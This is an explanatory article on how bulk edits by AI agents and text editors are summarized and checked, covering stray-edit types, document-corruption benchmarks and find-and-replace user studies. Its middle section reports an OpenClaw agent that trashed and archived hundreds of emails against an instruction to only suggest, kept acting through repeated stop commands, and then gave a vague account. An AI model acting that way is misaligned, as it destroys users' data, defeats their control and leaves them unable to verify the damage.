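# Summarizing bulk edits across hundreds of records, files or messages

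## What a bulk edit is and what its summary has to show

A bulk edit is one task that changes many records, files or messages, usually by one instruction. Examples include replacing a word throughout a long document and reassigning all of a departing salesperson's customers to a colleague. People have made such changes for decades with search-and-replace commands and database queries. An AI agent, a program in which a language model operates other software for a person, can now make them from a sentence of plain English. The person who gave the instruction will not read thousands of results, so they depend on a summary of what changed, and one wrong change among thousands of right ones may not be visible in it.

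Gemini Enterprise, an AI assistant for companies, can add or remove labels on many Gmail messages in response to a single plain-language request, according to Google. Outside programs can also label Gmail messages in bulk. According to *Method*, Google's reference page for that operation, each request contains up to 1,000 message identifiers and the labels to add to or remove from all of those messages. Relabeling 5,000 messages therefore takes at least five requests. When a request succeeds, Gmail returns an empty response, which doesn't list the messages that changed or the labels they had before. A program therefore has to create any summary for the user, either from the identifiers the agent sent or by comparing the mailbox with a copy from before the task.

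A bulk edit in a customer database usually changes one field. HubSpot's *Bulk edit records* explains how to do this by hand in HubSpot, a system for managing contacts, companies and deals. The user filters a table, selects every record in the view, picks one property and enters one new value. In text and single-choice fields, that value overwrites whatever each record held. An agent can also update records through a connector between HubSpot and Anthropic's AI model Claude. HubSpot's instructions for the connector give a limit of 10 records at a time, so updating 5,000 customers would take 500 rounds.

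The third example is a folder of files. Anthropic's *Cowork* (2026) introduced an agent that works inside a folder on the user's computer and can reorganize a downloads folder by sorting and renaming each file. Anthropic also warned that Claude might misinterpret its instructions. Real folders are large enough for this to matter. In the blog post *I tried using Claude Cowork to organize 2,200 files in my Downloads*, a user gave the agent several years' worth of duplicates, old installers, unread PDFs and images with meaningless names, and advised readers to back up key files first.

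### Why a list of every change stops working

The obvious summary of an edit is a list of everything that changed. Programmers call such a list a diff, after a program that Hunt and McIlroy presented at Bell Laboratories in *An Algorithm for Differential File Comparison* (1976). In their example, one file has the lines a, b, c, d, e, f and g, and a second has the lines w, a, b, x, y, z and e. The program lists three steps that turn the first file into the second: add w at the top, change c and d into x, y and z, and delete f and g. It omits a, b and e because they did not change. Hunt and McIlroy designed the program to find the smallest number of line changes needed.

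A diff is short when most of a file stays the same and the changes are few. A bulk edit can leave most items alone and still produce thousands of changes, and a better algorithm won't shorten the list, because every entry records a real change. Reading 5,000 entries at three seconds each would take a person more than four hours.

Review software also has limits. For GitHub, a site where programmers store and review code, *Repository limits* lists a maximum of 300 files in a single diff and 20,000 lines in a pull request, which is a proposed set of changes awaiting review. Anything over the limit does not appear, so a reviewer of a change to 5,000 files would see at most 6 percent of them. GitHub's *Pull request files changed public preview experience September 11 updates* (2025) announced a gradual increase to 1,000 files on a redesigned page. When a pull request has a large number of changes,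 that page shows one file at a time, with next and previous buttons.

Asking the user to approve each change beforehand still makes them read every change, only earlier. *Cluster-Based Find and Replace* (Miller and Marshall, 2004) describes how this goes wrong in text editors, which usually let the user either confirm each replacement or make them all at once. If nearly every answer is Yes, a bored user starts pressing Yes without thinking, which makes the confirmation worthless. Replacing everything at once avoids the boredom, but the user has to trust that the search pattern matches only the text that should change. Miller and Marshall observed that writing such a precise pattern is much like programming.

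AI agents now give users much the same two options. Gemini Agent, an experimental feature that can categorize email, has Confirm and Decline buttons for each task and a Confirm all button, according to Google's *Use Gemini Agent for multi-step tasks in Gemini Apps*. With HubSpot's connector, users can require approval for every update and type Yes or No to the changes Claude proposes, or choose a setting that may let edits go through without asking. When Claude uses its Gmail connector, which can label messages, it asks before each action by default. In Auto mode, actions can run without asking unless an automated check flags them as risky or the user's organization requires approval, and the check can miss risky actions, according to Anthropic's *Use Google Workspace connectors*.

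*CHARLES* (He, Meliou and Fariha, 2024), which presents a system for summarizing the differences between two versions of a database table, describes a tension between accounting for the changes accurately and being brief and plain enough for a person to take in. A list of every altered cell is as precise as a summary can be, but the paper assumes, without measuring it, that such a list overwhelms the reader. If the full list is too long to read, people will read something shorter, which has to leave out some detail. The main risk is that the omitted detail includes the one wrong item.

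### Four kinds of stray edit

A stray edit is a wrong result on one item in an otherwise correct bulk edit. The invented mailbox below contains one of each kind.

An example mailbox holds 20,000 messages, each with a single label for simplicity, although Gmail allows several. The owner tells an agent to change the label Billing to Invoices on every 2025 message with an invoice attached, and to change nothing else. The agent changes 5,000 messages, 4,997 correctly and three incorrectly, and misses another that it should have changed.

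| Messages | Label before | Label after | Correct label | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4,997 from 2025 with an invoice | Billing | Invoices | Invoices | right |
| 1 from 2024 | Billing | Invoices | Billing | out-of-scope edit |
| 1 from 2025 with an invoice | Billing | Internal | Invoices | wrong-value edit |
| 1 from 2025 with a contract named invoice.pdf | Billing | Invoices | Billing | misjudged edit |
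| 1 from 2025 with an invoice | Billing | Billing | Invoices | missed edit |
| 14,999 others | any | unchanged | unchanged | right |

An out-of-scope edit is a change to an item that the instruction did not cover. The owner limited the task to 2025, so the agent should not have changed the message from 2024, regardless of what was attached to it.

A wrong-value edit changes the right item but gives it the wrong new value. The message now labeled Internal needed a new label but got the wrong one. Ordinary search-and-replace also produces these errors. In Miller and Marshall's example, someone replaces "jaguar" with "panther" throughout a text, and a capitalized "Jaguar" becomes a lowercase "panther".

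A missed edit is an item that should have changed but did not. Unlike in the other cases, nothing happened to the message. It is among the 15,000 messages the agent left alone, and the other 14,999 are correct as they are.

A misjudged edit fits the letter of the rule but is wrong for that item. Suppose the owner's instruction is turned into a stated rule, meaning a version that a program can test on each message: the date falls in 2025, the label is Billing, and the file name of an attachment contains the word "invoice". The contract named invoice.pdf meets all three conditions, and one has to open the file to learn that it isn't an invoice, so relabeling it is a misjudged edit. Relabeling the 2024 message is out of scope because its date fails the test. The distinction depends on how the rule is worded. If the program could reliably recognize an invoice by its contents, the contract would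 also fail the test, and relabeling it would count as out of scope.

Some misjudged edits have been published. Miller and Marshall collected errors that apparently all came from search-and-replace, including "arjpgicial turf" on a website that seems to have switched its images from TIFF to JPEG, and "eLabourated" in a *Wall Street Journal* article that also mentioned the British Labour Party. In a Reuters bulletin, the Indian city of Amritsar became "AmriCzar". Each replacement changed the letters exactly as instructed. Miller and Marshall classify errors more coarsely. They call text that matches the pattern but should stay as it is a "false match", which covers both out-of-scope and misjudged edits, and text that the pattern fails to catch a "false miss", which corresponds to a missed edit.

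The number of messages the owner wanted moved from Billing to Invoices is easy to confuse with the number the agent moved, because both are 4,999. The agent correctly moved 4,997 of the messages the owner wanted in Invoices, but it sent one to Internal and overlooked another. It also moved two messages from Billing to Invoices that the owner didn't want there, which is why the totals match.

These errors make only small differences to the requests Gmail receives. The out-of-scope and misjudged edits each add one extra identifier to a list of up to a thousand. For the missed edit, the agent left an identifier off every list, and for the wrong-value edit, it sent an identifier with the wrong label.

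### Systematic errors

A systematic error affects many items in the same way. For example, the agent might think the owner meant 2024 instead of 2025, or label all 5,000 messages Internal. Emptying an inbox the agent was supposed to sort is also a systematic error, and far more harmful than any stray edit in the example. Systematic errors are hard to overlook, and most summaries reveal them. If all 5,000 messages are labeled Internal, the owner will notice on opening almost any of them, and the count for that label will be off by thousands.

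Precautions that work against systematic errors can be useless against stray ones. HubSpot advises users of its Claude connector to update a single record before making bulk changes. This is sensible because if the agent has misunderstood which field to change, the mistake will probably show up on the first record, before it reaches the other 4,999. But the owner learns nothing about the contract named invoice.pdf from a trial on one ordinary message from 2025.

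The same cause can produce either kind of error. A rule that labels messages by file name makes one misjudged edit in this mailbox because one contract has a misleading name. In a company whose lawyers save every contract as invoice.pdf, the same rule would mislabel hundreds of messages, and the error would be systematic.

### Diffs, totals, transition tables and change groups

A diff of the mailbox lists 5,000 entries, one for each changed message, with its old and new label.

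Totals give the number of messages under each label before and after the task, but not which messages moved. Here, Billing goes down by 5,000, Invoices goes up by 4,999 and Internal goes up by one.

A transition table counts messages by old and new label together, so it has 4,999 under Billing to Invoices, one under Billing to Internal, and the remaining 15,000 in the cells where the old and new labels are the same. Geographers call such tables cross-tabulation matrices and use them to study how land changes from one use to another. *Detecting important categorical land changes while accounting for persistence* divides the changes in such a table into net change and swap. Swap occurs when a category loses land in one place and gains the same amount in another. The mailbox would have a swap if ten messages went from Billing to Internal while ten others went the other way. The totals for both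 labels would not change, but the transition table would have a ten in each of two cells.

A change group is a set of edits that a summary presents together because they are alike. If edits are alike when they share an old label and a new label, the mailbox has one group of 4,999 edits and one singleton, or group of one, which is the message relabeled Internal. If the messages must also be from the same year, the message from 2024 becomes a second singleton and 4,998 edits remain in the large group.

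## How agents go wrong when they change many things: a deleted inbox and two editing benchmarks

In February 2026 an AI agent trashed and archived, by its own later account, hundreds of emails in Summer Yue's inbox, though she had told it to suggest changes and make none. Yue is director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, where she works on getting AI systems to do what people intend. The agent described what it had done in a few sentences, so the case shows what information a person has when a bulk edit comes with almost no summary.

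### The instruction and the deletions

The agent, OpenClaw, is open-source software that can work through a person's email and calendar. Yue ran it on a Mac mini and sent it instructions through WhatsApp, according to Landymore's *Meta’s Head of AI Safety Just Made a Mistake*. It had behaved well for weeks on a "toy" inbox of unimportant mail before Yue used it on the real one. Willison (2026) quotes Yue's instruction, which asked the agent to check this inbox too and suggest what it would archive or delete, and ended "don't action until I tell you to".

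A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window, and here the emails shared this window with the conversation. When the window fills up, OpenClaw replaces the older part of the conversation with a short summary, a step called compaction. According to Yue, the real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, and the instruction to wait was lost in the process. The toy inbox had presumably never filled the window.

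In Yue's screenshots, as Willison describes them, one of the agent's commands included the comment "trash EVERYTHING in inbox older than Feb 15", with an exception for messages already on a keep list. At 6:00 p.m. Yue asked what was going on. Over the next three minutes Yue told the agent not to do that, then to stop, then to stop again in capitals. The agent kept issuing commands, one of them with a note to keep looping until everything old was gone. Yue could not stop the agent from the phone, so ran to the Mac mini and killed every process on it.

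Yue later asked the agent whether it remembered the instruction. According to the Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*, the agent said it did and admitted breaking it: "I bulk-trashed and archived hundreds of emails from your inbox". It apologized, promised that this would not happen again, and said it had added a new rule to its memory to show the plan and get approval before acting.

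The reply gave only a rough number and an apology. It did not identify the messages or say how many were trashed and how many were archived, which matters because Gmail erases trashed mail after 30 days but keeps archived mail. "Hundreds" is also too vague to check a repair against, since someone who recovers 340 messages from the trash can't tell whether there were more.

The reply gave no criterion either, although the agent's own command contained one. "Older than February 15 and not on the keep list" is nearly a stated rule, and a program with the keep list could have checked every message against it. The program could then have listed the messages the agent meant to remove and any it removed in breach of the rule.

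The agent's claim to remember the instruction is weak evidence about the cause. Yue's question repeated the instruction, so an agent that no longer had it in its context could have given the same answer.

### What Yue posted and what the press added

Yue's posts cover the instruction, the toy inbox, the compaction and her dash to the computer. Asked whether this had been a deliberate test, Yue called it a "rookie mistake" and blamed overconfidence after the weeks of good results. A less often quoted reply appears in Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*. Someone had suggested that the agent was following standing instructions to be proactive. Yue answered that she had deleted all of those she could find, might have missed one, and had not figured that part out yet. Compaction is Yue's own diagnosis, and she had not ruled out a leftover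 instruction, but several outlets reported it as settled fact.

The press also disagreed about the size of the loss. Çıtak (2026), in *Meta head Summer Yue loses 200+ emails to rogue OpenClaw agent*, put it at more than 200 emails, but that figure isn't in Yue's quoted posts or the agent's quoted reply. The same article says the agent recognized its error and stopped, whereas Yue described killing the processes. Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director* says the agent started wiping the entire inbox. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) records only an attempt to delete emails, while the OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* reports hundreds deleted, in a text labeled "AI generated". PC Gamer pointed to a claim that the single word "stop" would have aborted the agent, noted that Yue never sent that word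 alone, and allowed that the story might not be real. A list of the deleted messages' identifiers would have settled most of these disagreements.

The instruction authorized no changes, so every message the agent moved was an out-of-scope edit. The error was systematic, and Yue caught it within minutes because the commands were scrolling past on a phone.

More worryingly, Yue's trial run gave no warning, even though it went far beyond the one-record test that HubSpot advises. The failure depended on the size of the inbox. Fortune (2026) likewise concludes that the real inbox was too large for the "check with me" prompts that had worked in the pilot. The approval step was also only a sentence in a chat, whereas a Confirm button that the software enforces doesn't depend on what is left in the model's context.

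### Documents that come back damaged

Yue could see the deletions happening, but *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) studies errors that nobody is watching for. Its benchmark, DELEGATE-52, has 310 work environments in 52 professional domains, including accounting, crystallography and music notation. Each environment contains a real document, five to ten editing tasks, and some related files that the tasks don't need.

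Checking an edit normally requires a correct answer to compare it with, and writing thousands of those by hand takes a lot of work. Laban and colleagues avoided this by pairing every instruction with its reverse. In one test, the model splits a nonprofit's accounting ledger into separate files by expense category. Then, in a new session, it merges the files back into one ledger in date order. A perfect model would return the original ledger, so any difference is damage caused by the model's edits.

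The score, sim(s, ŝ), compares the original document s with the returned document ŝ. It runs from 0 to 1, where 1 means the meaning is fully preserved. The researchers wrote a separate similarity function for each domain. For recipes, the ingredients and steps count for 40 percent each and the tips for 20 percent. Changing 200 grams of butter to 800 lowers the score considerably, while rewriting 200 grams as 0.2 kilograms does not lower it.

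The main experiment chained ten round trips, or 20 edits, for each of 19 models. By the end, the models had lost half of the document's content on average, and the three strongest had lost about a quarter. The table gives their scores as percentages. A critical failure is a single round trip that lowers the score by at least 10 points.

| Model | Score after 2 edits | Score after 20 edits | Runs with a critical failure | Share of damage from critical failures |
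| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 80.9 | 38.1 | 86.3 |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 94.2 | 73.1 | 49.7 | 86.1 |
| GPT 5.4 | 94.3 | 71.5 | 55.2 | 80.9 |

Laban and colleagues attribute about 80 percent of the damage to a few critical failures. They found that models typically returned a document almost intact for several rounds, then lost 10 to 30 points or more in a single round. More than 60 percent of Gemini 3.1 Pro's runs had no such failure in 20 edits.

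The "sparse errors" occur in few rounds, but they are large when they occur. If an agent changed the labels on 5,000 messages and each message counted equally, a 10-point drop would mean 500 wrong labels, while one wrong label would lower the score by only 0.02 points. Stray edits would therefore fall within the remaining fifth of the damage, which comes from drops below 10 points. A model counts as "ready" in a domain if it scores at least 98 percent on the benchmark after 20 edits. On the same scale, the mailbox would pass with 100 wrong labels.

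When weaker models damaged content, they mostly deleted it, while frontier models mostly corrupted it, meaning that an element was still there but wrong. Counting the items before and after an edit reveals deletions but not corruption, so this check becomes less useful as models improve.

The other concerns missed edits, which a round trip can hide. If a model is asked to convert every amount in the ledger to euros and skips one, then skips the same amount when converting back, the ledger matches the original and gets a perfect score. Laban and colleagues had GPT 5.4 judge 12,409 individual editing steps and found that 16.7 percent carried out only part of the instruction. Even among round trips that scored 98 or more, the share was 9.5 percent. The sample came from all 19 models and every range of scores, so these aren't error rates for ordinary work with a good model, but they do suggest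 that the benchmark understates how much the models left undone.

### How far this is from updating records

DELEGATE-52 differs from a bulk edit of records in several ways, most of which make the benchmark harder. The model usually has to rewrite the whole document, so it can damage lines it had no reason to touch, whereas an agent that relabels an email can't garble its text. The benchmark also leaves out tasks that a short program could do, such as sorting a spreadsheet, and many bulk edits are tasks like that. Its headline scores are measured after 20 successive edits to one document, not after a single instruction.

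Four GPT models scored 6 points lower on average with tools for running code and editing files than without them, though GPT 5.4 lost only about 3. Microsoft's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability*, which the research team published after the paper drew attention, cautions that the tool setup was simple. It also describes the benchmark as a stress test and points out that commercial systems can add checking steps that reduce the damage.

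Some results apply better to bulk edits. Longer documents were damaged more. After 20 edits, GPT 5.4 scored 91.4 percent on documents of about 1,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read) and 59.9 percent on documents of about 10,000. Tasks that involved classifying, splitting or merging were also harder than tasks that involved changing strings of text. An agent that has to read each attachment to decide whether it is an invoice is doing the harder kind of task, even if applying the label afterwards is trivial.

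The models are also getting better quickly. GPT 4o ended at 14.7 percent, and GPT 5.4, released 16 months later, ended at 71.5 percent. No DELEGATE-52 scores for later models seem to be public, but today's best models would probably do less damage than the table shows.

### Edits that don't spread far enough

*What Else Needs Fixing?* (Kikuta, 2026) sorts errors into categories closer to the four kinds of stray edit. The study tests whether a model that changes one thing also changes everything that depends on it. In one example, a user plans a trip starting May 14, with a flight two days after the start, a hotel check-in three days after the start, and a reminder to call the hotel one day before check-in. The assistant stores only the resulting dates. When the user moves the start to May 17, the model has to shift every date that depends on it and leave the rest of the file unchanged.

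The benchmark has 150 such cases, 120 of them for testing. The files have 10, 50 or 100 elements and hold data such as invoices, project schedules and access plans. Kikuta counts a case as complete only if the final file matches the reference answer exactly. When given both the file and the conversation, the six models completed between 68.3 and 93.0 percent of cases in one attempt, with GPT-5.4-mini scoring highest, and left at least one error in the other 7 to 32 percent.

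Qwen3.5-122b, one of the larger models, completed 90.3 percent of cases when given both the conversation and the file, and 81.7 percent with the file alone. Compaction can remove the same kind of information from an agent's context partway through a task.

Kikuta divides the errors into misses, over-edits (out-of-scope edits) and wrong values. The study has no category for misjudged edits, because it avoids cases where people might disagree about the right answer. For most of the methods tested, more than half of the errors were misses. This is a problem for anyone who relies on a summary, because even a complete diff would not show the edits a model failed to make.

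Kikuta also ran each model several times on the same case and combined the answers, which showed a trade-off between misses and over-edits. Accepting only changes that every run agreed on cut the completion rate by 13 to 21 points, and nearly all the remaining errors were misses. Accepting any change that any run proposed brought in many over-edits. Having the model pick the best of several complete answers worked most consistently and added 3.3 to 12.5 points. Disagreements between runs might also help a person decide which items to check, but Kikuta used them only to choose a final answer.

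All six models were small or mid-sized, so stronger ones should make fewer mistakes. As a rough indication of how many, a human annotator had to correct 22 of the 150 reference answers that Claude Opus 4.8 drafted for the benchmark.

This setting is closer to a bulk edit than DELEGATE-52 is, because the model sends a list of specific changes and leaves everything else untouched. But the files are small, a language model wrote the conversations, and working out which dates depend on which is harder than applying one rule to every record. Benchmarks that grade the final state of a company database are closer in subject to bulk edits. In July, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that Claude Fable 5 had the top score on one of them, at 51 percent. Neither that score nor the two editing benchmarks show how many records per thousand would be wrong after a mass update.

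A rough calculation shows why even a low error rate matters at this scale. Suppose a model gets 100 elements entirely right 93 percent of the time, which is generous because Kikuta's best figure averages over smaller files too. If errors are independent, the model would get 5,000 elements entirely right with probability 0.93 to the 50th power, or less than 3 percent. Relabeling messages by a simple rule should go much better. But even if the model got every message in a batch of 100 right 99.9 percent of the time, about one in twenty bulk edits of 5,000 messages would still contain an error.

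## Grouping and highlighting matches before a mass replacement: two text-editor experiments

If about one bulk edit in twenty contains an error, a person who can't read all 5,000 changes needs help choosing which ones to check. In the early 2000s, two research projects built tools for this into a text editor. One highlighted matches that looked unlike the rest, and the other grouped similar matches so that the user could replace or skip a whole group at once. Both projects tested whether people left fewer errors behind.

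### Why confirming each match and replacing them all both fail

Text editors of that time offered only two options, confirming each replacement or making them all at once, and both led to errors. The Danish user guide for Windows for Workgroups 3.11 contained the word "stogard", apparently because a translator had replaced the English "and" with the Danish "og" everywhere, including inside "standard". A *Wall Street Journal* article contained "eLabourated" because someone had corrected the spelling of the British "Labor" Party by replacing every "labor" in the text with "Labour".

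Marshall's 2003 master's thesis, an earlier account of the work by Miller and Marshall, has an example in which neither replacing every match at once nor confirming each one works well. A copying fault has turned every quotation mark and apostrophe in a paragraph into a question mark. Of the eleven question marks, five should be double quotation marks, five should be apostrophes, and one is correct. Replacing them all with double quotation marks produces `don"t`, and replacing them all with apostrophes puts apostrophes where quotation marks belong. A careful user could run three replace-all commands, each with its own pattern, but would have no guarantee that the patterns were right. Confirming each match takes eleven decisions, which is easy here but impractical for 5,000 matches.

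### How outlier highlighting works

Outlier highlighting was added to simultaneous editing, a method described in *Interactive Simultaneous Editing of Multiple Text Regions* (Miller and Myers, 2001). The user marks a set of similar passages, called records, and edits one of them, and the editor makes the equivalent change in all the others at once. The editor has to infer the intended change from the user's example, and it can be wrong. In one case, a user clicks just before the last four digits of a phone number. The editor generalizes the click to "just before the second number" and places a cursor there in every record. This puts the cursor in the wrong place in (724) 421-7359, where the second number is 421.

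The user can correct a wrong guess by clicking in the record where it failed, giving a second example, or unselecting the mistake. The user has to notice the mistake first, and the original design left them to scan the records and check where the cursors were.

*Outlier Finding*, which Miller and Myers also published in 2001, added a warning. When the editor extends a selection to all the records, it highlights the most unusual selections, on the expectation that they are more likely to be wrong. It chooses them in four steps:

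1. The program describes every item by a list of yes/no features, such as "starts with a capital letter", "comes just before a number" or "is inside a table". Some features come from a library of patterns. The program finds others in the text itself, for example by looking for an opening string that at least half of the items share.
2. It works out the median item, which has each feature that most of the items have and lacks the others. This may not match any real item.
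3. It measures how far each item is from the median. Each feature has a weight, which the program also sets automatically.
4. It highlights items whose distance is above a threshold, up to a maximum number.

The distance in the third step is the ordinary straight-line distance, with weights:

d(x) = √( Σ wₖ (xₖ − mₖ)² )

Here xₖ is 1 if the item has feature k and 0 if it doesn't, mₖ is the same for the median item, and wₖ is the feature's weight. A feature therefore adds its full weight to an item's distance if the item differs from the majority on that feature, and nothing otherwise.

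In the example mailbox, suppose the program records four features of each of the 5,000 changed messages, all with a weight of 1: whether the date is in 2025, whether an attachment's file name contains "invoice", whether the old label was Billing, and whether the new label is Invoices. The 4,997 correct messages have all four features, so their distance is 0. The message labeled Internal differs in its new label and has a distance of 1. The message from 2024 differs in its date and has a distance of at least 1, so both would stand out. The contract named invoice.pdf has all four features, so its distance is also 0 and it would look the same as a correct edit.

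With more features, the weights begin to matter. Suppose the program also records when each message arrived, with 3,000 in the morning and 2,000 in the afternoon. With equal weights, 2,000 ordinary afternoon messages are then as far from the median as a message that is wrong only in its label. To keep the stray edits visible, the program has to give more weight to features on which nearly all the items agree.

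The method assumes that most of the items are right and that the wrong ones differ from them in some feature the program can detect. The first assumption fails for systematic errors. If the agent wrongly labeled 4,999 messages Internal and correctly labeled one Invoices, the program would highlight the only correct message. The second assumption fails for many misjudged edits, though better features can help. For example, checking whether the attachment contains the word "agreement" would probably separate the contract from the invoices. The editor's users could add their own patterns to the library, but they would add this one only if they had already thought of the problem.

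### What highlighting did for users

*Outlier Finding* reports that highlighting substantially reduced errors in Miller and Myers's user study. But a highlight only means that an item is unusual, and users may think it marks an error. A correct but unusual name stays highlighted even after the user checks it. Users may change correct items to clear the highlights, or learn that highlights are often harmless and stop looking at them. An interface could avoid some of this by letting users mark items as checked.

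Miller and Marshall mention similar warnings in other software. Microsoft Excel highlighted formulas inconsistent with those in neighboring cells, and a spell-checker from the 1970s sorted a document's words by how improbable their three-letter sequences were. The spell-checker compared each word with the rest of the document, so, like outlier highlighting, it didn't need a list of correct answers.

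### How cluster-based find and replace works

Miller and Marshall built their system in the same experimental editor, LAPIS, and used nearly the same features, but they showed all the matches instead of only the strange ones. They hypothesized that people would work faster and more accurately if they could make one decision for many similar matches and save their attention for the rest.

The program first drops any feature that all the matches share, since such a feature can't distinguish between them. It then groups two matches together only if they agree on every remaining feature. It lists the largest groups first, each under a heading such as "4 related matches", and puts ungrouped matches at the end without a heading. Users can select a whole group with one click or pick out individual matches within it.

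In the paragraph with eleven question marks, this rule produces four groups. Two contain only question marks that should become apostrophes, and one contains only those that should become opening quotation marks. The last has three matches, two that should become closing quotation marks and the real question mark, so a user who accepts the whole group makes one wrong replacement. Marshall attributes this to the paragraph's short length and says it would not happen in a larger document. The later experiment supports that for one text, a 563-word document with the same problem and 35 question marks, only one of which should stay. The program sorted them into 22 groups, and 21 of these needed replacing, which leaves the remaining group for the real question mark.

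### The 16-person experiment

Sixteen people, mostly college students and all familiar with find and replace, each did four tasks. They did two with the grouped interface and two with a conventional one modeled on Microsoft Word and Notepad.

- In the calendar task, they changed "M" to "Monday" in the dates of an exam schedule, but not in people's initials or elsewhere.
- In the quotation task, they restored the quotation marks and apostrophes described above.
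- In the figure task, they removed the asterisk from "figure*" except in two kinds of formatting command.
- In the labor task, they changed all forms of "labor" to the British spelling without damaging "elaborate" or "laboratory".

When a participant said a task was finished, the experimenters compared the document with the correct version. If it had errors, they told the participant so, but not how many or where, and the participant kept working until the document was correct. The table gives the median time to reach a correct document, in minutes and seconds. The error rates are the share of participants whose document still had at least one error when they first said they were finished. These rates approximate how often people believe everything is right when it isn't, which is what matters for a bulk edit.

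| Task | Matches | Groups | Time, conventional | Time, grouped | Errors, conventional | Errors, grouped |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Calendar | 97 | 11 | 8:29 | 2:58 | 71% | 13% |
| Quotation | 35 | 22 | 4:27 | 10:05 | 25% | 38% |
| Figure | 55 | 25 | 4:43 | 3:29 | 50% | 38% |
| Labor | 54 | 44 | 4:57 | 5:21 | 63% | 63% |

Grouping clearly helped in the calendar task. With a well-chosen search pattern, a user of the conventional interface had to check 97 matches, of which 73 needed changing. Grouping reduced these to 11 groups, and all 73 correct replacements were in four of them. People using grouping finished in about a third of the time. The comparison slightly favors the conventional interface, because Miller and Marshall excluded an attempt in which one of its users failed to reach a correct document within 30 minutes.

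In the quotation task, people took more than twice as long with groups. The grouped list showed only a little text around each match, and choosing the right mark sometimes required reading the whole sentence. When it did, users had to find the match in the document, where all the selected matches were highlighted the same way. One person found it by switching a match on and off to make it blink. This is a flaw in the display more than in the idea of grouping, but a summary of relabeled emails could easily have the same flaw if it showed only the subject line and the decision depended on the attachment.

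Average group size explains much of the results. The calendar groups averaged almost nine matches each, the figure groups about two, the quotation groups 1.6 and the labor groups 1.2. The labor task had 44 groups for 54 matches, so grouping saved hardly any decisions, and the error rates in that task were identical.

Miller and Marshall concluded that grouping may improve speed on some tasks but not accuracy. Each percentage in the table represents a few people. In the calendar task, five of seven conventional users left an error, compared with one of eight who had grouping. In the other three tasks combined, users of each interface produced 11 flawed documents out of 24, so the whole advantage in accuracy comes from the calendar task. That difference was statistically significant (p = .02), as were the differences in time for the calendar and quotation tasks. But the experiment included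 eight such comparisons on small samples, and none of the three would remain significant after the usual correction for that many comparisons.

### Whether the groups or the list helped

The grouped interface sorted the matches into groups and showed them all in a list, while the conventional interface showed one at a time. Either change could have helped. Marshall's thesis reports an earlier pilot study with 13 people, which added an interface with an ungrouped list in document order to try to separate their effects. Each person did one task with each interface.

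People made an average of 60 errors with the conventional interface, 44 with groups and 9.8 with the plain list. The plain list also produced the most error-free documents, five. These differences were not significant either, and the averages are misleading because a few documents contained enormous numbers of errors. For both the conventional and the grouped interface, the standard deviation was about twice the mean. One systematic error, such as changing every "M" in a schedule to "Monday", adds hundreds of errors to the count. Counting errors this way reveals little about whether people overlook a single one.

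The grouped interface was fastest, averaging 134 seconds compared with about 250 to 260 for the other two. The difference was significant only after Marshall removed four very slow attempts, two of them with the grouped interface.

The plain list's good result suggests that seeing all the matches together, each with some surrounding text, may be useful in itself. But both studies used at most a few hundred matches. A list of 5,000 changes in document order can't give the same benefit, because few people will read to the end of it.

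### How people used the groups

Before the experiments, Marshall tested paper versions of the interface with small numbers of users over four rounds. The results are useful for deciding how a summary should describe a group of edits.

The first versions described each group by the features its members shared, such as "just before Punctuation" and "not just after Tag". Users found these descriptions confusing and of little help in judging whether a group contained anything wrong. The descriptions accurately explained why the program had formed each group, but that had little to do with what users wanted to know. An early version also had a bar showing how typical each group was. Most users thought the bar repeated the number of matches, and nobody missed it after it was removed.

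Excerpts from the text worked better. Users could scan them and pick out the matches they wanted, and Miller and Marshall concluded that the best description of a group is its members. The program showed the first member of each closed group as an example, but users opened every group anyway because they didn't trust it to contain only one kind of match. This distrust frustrated them in an early version where they could only accept or reject whole groups.

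The final version therefore showed all the groups open from the start. But an open list of groups looks much like an ordinary list, and several people clicked on one match at a time as though the groups weren't there. Marshall suggested testing whether people treat groups as groups or just as a sorted list. Sorting alone has some value because a different match is easier to see in a long run of similar ones, but it doesn't reduce the amount of reading.

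This is a serious problem for large bulk edits. Grouping 5,000 edits saves people nothing if they open every group to check it, but otherwise they rely on one example to represent thousands of edits. In the mailbox, the first message in the group that moved from Billing to Invoices is almost certainly correct, but it provides no evidence about the contract or the message from 2024.

Nearly all users also tried to select every correct match before pressing Replace. Miller and Marshall had expected them to deal with one group at a time and had provided a button, first labeled "No, Omit", for removing unwanted matches from the list. Nobody used it, and some people feared it would delete text from the document. This suggests that people reviewing an agent's changes might also want to see the whole proposed set, adjust it and approve it once. Separate approvals would force them to work piecemeal,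 which these users avoided.

Listing the largest groups first makes sense when the goal is to finish quickly, because a few clicks deal with most of the matches. But it puts the edits most likely to be stray at the bottom. That does little harm in a summary with one large group and two singletons, but if there are 300 groups, a reader may never reach the end. Outlier highlighting instead ignores the large groups and marks unusual individual matches. Miller and Marshall did not test a grouped list with singletons at the top, which would be the obvious order for a summary meant to reveal errors.

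### Larger groups or purer ones

A group is pure if all its members should get the same decision. Users want large groups because they save work, and pure groups because they are safe to accept as a whole. Using more features makes groups purer but smaller, until almost every match is in a group of its own. Using too few puts matches that need different decisions in the same group.

In the mailbox, grouping by year as well as by label revealed the message from 2024, and the result was still easy to read. Adding the sender, the day of the week and the attachment size might produce hundreds of small groups. Twelve yes/no features allow 4,096 combinations, nearly one for every changed message.

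In a much larger collection, most groups were singletons. *The Garden of Forking Prompts* (2026) studied prompts people wrote to have stories generated. To group prompts that were edited versions of each other, it linked two prompts if they shared at least half of their combined content, then put all prompts connected by a chain of links into one group. This gave 22,999 groups of two or more and 68,271 singletons, so about three-quarters of the groups had one member. A bulk edit should produce a smaller share of singletons, because edits made under one instruction vary far less than prompts from many different people. Still, a summary that promises to show "the unusual ones" won't help if that includes most of the groups.

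Grouping by chains can also make groups too broad. If A resembles B and B resembles C, all three go into one group even if A and C have little in common. The strict rule in cluster-based find and replace avoids this by requiring every member of a group to have exactly the same features.

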